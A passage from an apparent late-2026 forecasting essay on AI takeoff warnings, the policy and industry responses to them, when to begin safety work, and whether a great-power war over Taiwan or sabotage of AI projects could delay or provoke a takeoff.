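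For people who follow AI only through headlines, Yudkowsky's forecast still looks fairly accurate. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 essay, compares them to a spectator at a racetrack, who sees only a flash whether a car passes at 150 miles an hour or 400. People noticed and discussed earlier advances, but when a major one arrives every month, an ordinary reader may see only steady progress.

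### Did anyone act?

Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, at least about what people in power would say. He didn't expect them to take up new ideas, because they were "old and set in their ways". On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (UK government, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting.

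China's state planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. In 2013 hardly anyone outside a few small groups warned of this danger.

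On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the agreement can't stop a race between the two countries that lead in AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so the law has to wait for an international agreement, which is harder to reach.

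Muehlhauser's forecast has held up best so far, because leaders know, or at least say they do, and they haven't coordinated. It is too early to call this a failure, since most of these statements are only weeks old. But in the successful effort to protect the ozone layer, eleven years passed between the National Academy's report and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the production of CFCs. On the same schedule, starting from November 2026, an AI treaty would arrive in late 2037, seven years after Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

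Companies can move faster. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first long stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and guard its weights better. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

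In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The low figure makes sense because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate doesn't count any safety improvements the company makes in those weeks, which were the purpose of the delay. But a pause by one company gives governments almost no extra time.

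The two sides also disagree about how much time people need. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He prefers laws that set the pace. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include outside auditing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants a pause as soon as possible and a deal with China.

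Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company gave up six weeks in a close race because concern had built up, much as Grace described, without a fire alarm. Grace has moved further since 2021. She writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping it too much. She also thinks that the people around her are too afraid of involving the public.

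### When to start work

How much warning people get affects what they should do beforehand. Grace has argued that if many people will see human-level AI coming, somebody will do the most urgent work when the time comes. Anyone who tries to do it earlier may only replace those people, or fail because it is hard to tell so far ahead what the work should be. In that case, early effort is better spent on things that take a long time to mature, such as building better institutions, redirecting AI research and doing technical work that a bigger team couldn't speed up. If AI will come as a surprise, only the few who already expect it will prepare, so they should go straight to the most important tasks, such as tools for controlling moderately powerful AI.

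An example with invented numbers shows how the chance of a clear warning affects the choice between quick and slow projects. A quick project is worth 1 if nobody else would have done it, but 0.2 if a warning would lead other people to do it anyway. A slow project takes five years and can't be started late. It is worth 3 if it is finished in time and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a clear warning is 80%, the quick project is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 on average, so the slow one is better if the chance of having five years left is above 12%. If the chance of a warning is 20%, the quick project is worth 0.84 on average, and that threshold rises to 28%.

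Hanson went further in 2017, arguing that a sudden local takeoff was still the main reason to work on AI risk so early. If AI develops gradually in many places, people can deal with problems as they appear, when they know what the systems look like and have more resources to fix them. That would be a good reason to wait if progress took several decades, but gradual progress can also be fast, and people might have only two years to solve a problem after it appears.

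Yudkowsky thinks that people who plan to act later are mostly fooling themselves. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would put off dealing with it. In MIRI's early days, Yudkowsky noticed that people who had donated one year usually donated the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He expects institutions to behave the same way, because one that ignores strong evidence now is unlikely to become competent when slightly stronger evidence arrives. Events in 2026 are partial evidence against his view, since several governments and companies that did little a few years ago have started to respond. But none of them has yet made large sacrifices, so this isn't a hard test of his prediction.

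The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 that work on a particular danger is often more useful close to the time, when people can see better what it requires. He argued that choosing a direction, training people and building up a field are more useful early, because all later work benefits from them. Research that has to happen in a fixed sequence also needs an early start, because adding more people doesn't allow consecutive steps to be done at the same time.

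Ord was planning for decades, and in late 2026 it is unclear whether decades remain. If Christiano's estimate is right, there is a one-in-three chance that any work needing more than a year will come too late, unless somebody slows AI down. In the other two thirds of cases, slower work may still pay off, but little of it will get done if everyone works on emergencies. Finding ways to get a clear warning earlier, an item on Grace's list, makes sense on either schedule. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 can start providing such a warning within months, and having them there would be at least as useful if a takeoff were ten years away.

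## Could a world war come first?

People who expect the world to be transformed before a small project could start a takeoff also assume that AI development continues without interruption. A world war could interrupt it. The war might delay a takeoff, end the race to start one, or leave the survivors to begin again with very different odds.

### Vinge's "bad afternoon"

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He gave no odds for the catastrophes, so he may have thought one of them was more likely than the Singularity.

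The war Vinge described in that talk comes after AI has already failed. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", software never catches up with hardware, and the Singularity still hasn't happened by 2040. In his scenario "A Return to MADness", environmental problems that a Singularity might have cured then push nations back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War policy of deterring a nuclear attack by ensuring that the attacker would be destroyed too. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the few survivors gradually die out. He thought people had forgotten how narrowly they escaped this between 1970 and 1990, when the superpowers could have fired tens of thousands of weapons within days, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

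Six years later, in *MADness*, Vinge (2013) no longer assumed that AI had failed first, so a war could come before the Singularity. He ranked war between great powers as the greatest threat when he multiplied likelihood by destructiveness, and he thought humanity had survived the twentieth century more by luck than wisdom. He found mutually assured destruction (MAD) more frightening than the common worry that cheap weapons will let a few malicious individuals do enormous harm. MAD employs hundreds of thousands of a rich society's most inventive people, and the systems they build may have to act faster than anyone can think. If people avoid blowing themselves up, he wrote, they will have time to create marvels.

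He expected a full return to MAD planning to be visible to the public, so a great war might have warning signs. He recommended studying how the First World War began and asked whether small countries could again draw in large ones.

### A third front

Taiwan is the small country that most worries people who follow AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post written during the American war with Iran, imagines a war over Taiwan joining those over Ukraine and Iran. Russia and China already coordinate against the United States, and the United States had moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. China's president, Xi Jinping, has told his armed forces to be ready by 2027 to win a war for Taiwan. The post notes that this does not mean China plans to attack that year, but a long war in Iran would give it an opportunity. In the scenario that prompted the post, Taiwan falls, economic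 warfare bursts America's AI bubble, and China has the world's leading AI industry by 2030.

This scenario is about who wins the race, and it assumes AI development continues. One reply accepted that assumption and asked for a new version of the *AI 2027* forecast in which America loses its Taiwanese chips and the two countries have about the same computing power. Neither country's leading company would then have a lead to give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned. Another reply argued that war would set both countries back. China is the world's most important manufacturer and the United States is one of its biggest customers, so a halt in trade could cause an economic crisis in both. Even without a nuclear exchange, the two could wreck each other's power grids with cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, which burn out electronics.

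Both replies could be right, since a war can slow everybody down and still leave neither side ahead. A takeoff would then come later, but the companies would be under at least as much pressure to hurry.

### What a war would break

Chip factories are the most vulnerable part of the AI industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than half of the world's semiconductors and nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that an invasion of Taiwan would stop most of the world's production of AI chips even without a wider war, because other countries would respond with sanctions.

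Estimates of how long this would last differ. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second estimate assumes that factories elsewhere also depend on Taiwanese materials, and that nobody could quickly replace Taiwan's engineers, who know how to get a high share of working chips out of very difficult processes. A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they exaggerated the world's dependence on TSMC, since Samsung was only about one generation of chips behind and Intel about two.

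Even a complete halt in chip production would not stop AI progress, because existing chips would keep running and researchers would keep improving their methods. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods multiply its effect by a further factor of g each year. If the growth in computation stopped, effective computation would grow by a factor of g each year instead of 5g. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at ln(g) / ln(5g) of its old pace, which is 41% for g = 3 and 59% for g = 10.

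At those rates, a 20-month halt would set AI back by about twelve or eight months, and a 15-year halt by about nine or six years. The true setback could be larger, because chips wear out and some new methods only help in ever bigger training runs. It could also be smaller for a while, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training.

The United States might keep much of its lead over China. It would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, and it would stop selling chips to China, which also relies on Taiwan for much of its computation. But if Taiwan's factories survived, China might use them as leverage. The United States might loosen its export controls in exchange for peace, which would give China more computation than before.

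Other damage would add to the delay. Goldman Sachs counted 169 industries affected by a semiconductor shortage of about 20% after the pandemic, and a war over Taiwan would cause a far bigger shortage. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 200 megawatts for a hundred days, which a damaged power grid may be unable to supply. Funding could also run short. Forecasters expected the five largest American technology firms to invest about $760 billion in 2026, which is most of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. If private investors withdrew, a government at war could hardly pay for all of that on top of its military spending.

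A smaller war does less harm. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later OpenAI's agents still solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### War can also speed things up

Governments at war have often paid for technology that nobody would have funded in peacetime. In the Second World War, Britain built the electronic computer Colossus to break German codes, and the US Army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. War can also hold technology back. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, but German officials refused to fund an electronic successor, and Allied bombs destroyed the original in 1943.

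Whether leaders would want AI badly enough to go to war over it depends on when they notice what it can do. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes superhuman AI seriously. Forecasters tend to leave out this possibility. In one scenario from the *AI 2027* team, for example, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

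According to the post, if leaders did grasp AI's importance during a war, there would probably be secret Manhattan Projects, assassinations, attacks on chip factories and data centres, and little room for safety research. Enough mutual sabotage could delay AI considerably. But if a takeoff happened anyway, the public could be less prepared for it than in peacetime, because the war would have removed much of the warning. No government would let outside evaluators publish what they found inside a military project, and outsiders couldn't download its models to test them. Economic output wouldn't reveal a takeoff either, because wartime production and destruction would hide any effect of AI.

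### When the warning starts the war

Visible progress in AI could also cause a war. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis described an early version of this scenario in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. He expected people to watch machines become steadily smarter and to split into "Cosmists", who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects with godlike abilities), and "Terrans", who would go to war to stop them. He thought billions could die. His two camps cut across national borders, while most later writers worry about rival states.

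*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a 2024 essay, uses a theory by the political scientist James Fearon to explain how an AI takeoff could lead to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. But a state about to build a superweapon can't credibly promise not to use it, so its rival may attack before the weapon is ready. Rapid progress also makes military secrets more valuable, so each side knows less about the other's strength, and both may expect to win. Under pressure, leaders who barely understand the latest technology may also make mistakes.

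Even a small lead in AI could be enough to start a war. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider a step as drastic as striking American data centres.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this logic in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their argument as saying that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or strikes on its chips and power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think the AI powers are already in this position because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the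 standoff more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects count as threatening, and allowing inspections.

The possible attacks described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) range in severity from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of a rival's model to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. The threat of attack alone might keep AI weak if it made every country hold back its AI development.

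Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat would work. For it to work, every major power would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that its rivals did too, and expect them to attack any project that got close. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it bet, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Countries have rarely launched preventive strikes, even with good strategic reasons, and superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and it would become harder as AI did more of the work and error checking. One reader added that rivals can detect chip manufacturing and the first long stage of training, but that some of the biggest recent advances came from later, much smaller stages.

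Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three ways such pressures might lead to war and judged the chance of war to be low in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, they found in their research for RAND, an American policy institute, that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else from getting it, perhaps because a state that already has such AI can expect to lose less in the fighting. The closest precedent is mildly reassuring, since the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme.

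In a rough model, whether leaders attack a rival's project depends heavily on how likely they think they are to lose the race. Suppose they count losing as 100 units of harm, and a military strike would do them 20 units of harm and prevent the loss half the time. A strike then makes sense to them only if they think they have more than a 40% chance of losing. A cyberattack that does them 2 units of harm and works one time in ten makes sense above 20%. If a strike would do them 60 units of harm, because the target has nuclear weapons and might use them, it doesn't make sense even if they are certain they will lose. The last case is probably the most realistic for America and China, which helps explain why the absolute risk looks low. But each public sign of a coming takeoff raises the leaders' estimate of their chance of losing, and makes sabotage more tempting.

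Some people in Washington already want to plan for such attacks. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a research institute there, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare in case China reaches human-level AI first. The options include spying, cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called bombing data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

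The CNAS report also argues that a country with human-level AI would need time to turn it into wealth and military power, so its rivals would not have to treat its arrival as their last chance to act. China's leaders may not be thinking about such a deadline yet. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, considers it debatable whether Xi believes that human-level AI is near. It warns that faster American progress and tighter chip controls could convince him, and that China might then look for ways to slow the Americans down.

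Other proposals are less violent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to cope with advanced AI whoever builds it first. If that worked, leaders would have less to fear from losing the race, and the warning signs would be less likely to provoke an attack.

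Sabotage also works only against projects that a rival has found. Suppose half of all projects able to start a takeoff are visible and half are hidden, and attacks stop 20% of the visible ones but only 2% of the hidden ones. Hidden projects would then account for 55% of the takeoffs that happened. Sabotage would make takeoffs rarer, but a larger share of them would come without warning.

### How likely is an interruption?

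If the chance of a great war is p every year, the chance of at least one within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of war | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% |

These figures still have to be multiplied by the chance that the war would stop AI development. If that chance is 50%, a 2% yearly risk of war gives a 4.8% chance of an interruption within five years and 16.6% within twenty.

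Estimates of p differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war would keep AI from doing nearly all human work cheaply by 2043 at 30%, assuming that the technology was otherwise on track. Over twenty years, that is about 1.8% a year. This rate already includes the chance that the war stops AI, though only in the sense that AI misses the 2043 deadline. They chose a high figure because they expect AI to make war more likely. For example, a country like Russia might attack if American AI threatened to wipe out its exports and military power. When they add pandemics and depressions, the chance of an interruption rises to 40%.

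The betting odds on an invasion of Taiwan are much higher. When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, users of the prediction site Manifold put the chance at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Both figures imply about 11% a year, over roughly two and four years respectively. The post called 22% a bit high, and an invasion need not become a world war. One commenter suggested that it might escalate if Taiwan, which came close to having nuclear weapons in the 1980s, tried again to get them. Another replied that if China found out, the attempt would very probably start the war it was supposed to prevent.

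Surveys of experts don't narrow the range much. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, reported that 40% of the strategists it surveyed expected another world war by 2035. Somebody who thinks a war is 55% likely and somebody certain of it would both answer yes, so the 40% isn't an estimate of the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities in a 2024 study of nuclear risk. The median expert gave a 5% chance (about 0.25% a year) that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1%.

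Whether war comes before a takeoff also depends on how soon the takeoff would otherwise happen. If the yearly chance is w for a war that stops AI and s for a takeoff, and both are small, the war comes first with a probability of about w / (w + s). Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation corresponds to an s of roughly 5%. If w is 1%, the war would then come first about one time in six. With the same w and an s of one in three, as Christiano's estimate for the next year would suggest, the war comes first only about 3% of the time. Someone can therefore mostly ignore ordinary wars if they expect a takeoff very soon, but not if they expect it in the 2040s.

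But p probably won't stay constant if AI progress can provoke a war. Suppose p is 1% a year for three years, then 5% a year for two years as a takeoff becomes obvious. The chance of war over the five years is 12.4%, compared with 4.9% if p stays at 1%. A slow, obvious takeoff would therefore give people more time to prepare but could also make war more likely, because rival governments would have more time to panic.

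### After the war

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a nuclear war is unlikely to save humanity from dangerous AI by stopping it in time. Such a war would probably leave many survivors and most of the world's technical knowledge. The surviving powers would be poorer, more frightened and more hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for safety. The essay also warns that even a peaceful pause could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret.

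Vinge thought the most plausible future without a Singularity was a long series of disasters and recoveries. Its heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who dig useful old programs out of the ruins. Salvaging AI would be easier than he could have known in 2007. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, fits on a single ordinary hard disk, and anybody can copy the papers that explain how to train such models.

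None of the writers above says what this would mean for a small hidden project, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. The effect depends on the kind of war. If the war only cut off Taiwan's chips, the big data centres would still be standing, but hobbyists would find it hard to buy new hardware. By the diffusion lag formula with g = 3, somebody with one gaming card would be about eleven years behind a frontier project instead of eight, so a basement takeoff would be less likely to come first.

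A war that destroyed the data centres would have the opposite effect. If the largest surviving project had only a thousand gaming cards, a group with a hundred would be about two years behind it. No rich company would be selling weaker AI to the rest of the world, and the institutes that test new models might be gone. If a small group then found a way to start a takeoff, people rebuilding their cities would not have seen AI transform the economy first, and hardly anyone would be looking for signs.

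But the same war would make the group's work much harder. A single gaming card would need about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. With no new chips and g = 3, methods would have to improve for eleven years before the card could match the result in one year. Methods would probably improve more slowly after a nuclear war, because there would be fewer researchers and no large clusters for experiments. At g = 1.5, the wait would be about thirty years. Governments would also have first claim on the remaining hardware. About 580,000 gaming cards could in principle do as much arithmetic in a hundred days as Grok 4's training took, but only a state could seize that many and find the electricity to run them. A frightened state would have good reason to do so in secret. A takeoff after a nuclear war would therefore be more likely to start in a large, hidden military project.

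A small hidden project has its best chance if Byrnes is right that AI is missing one powerful idea which needs only about ten data-centre chips. A war that destroyed the large clusters would then take away the big projects' main advantage, the ability to run early, inefficient versions of the idea, while a few people with salvaged chips would have all the computation they needed.
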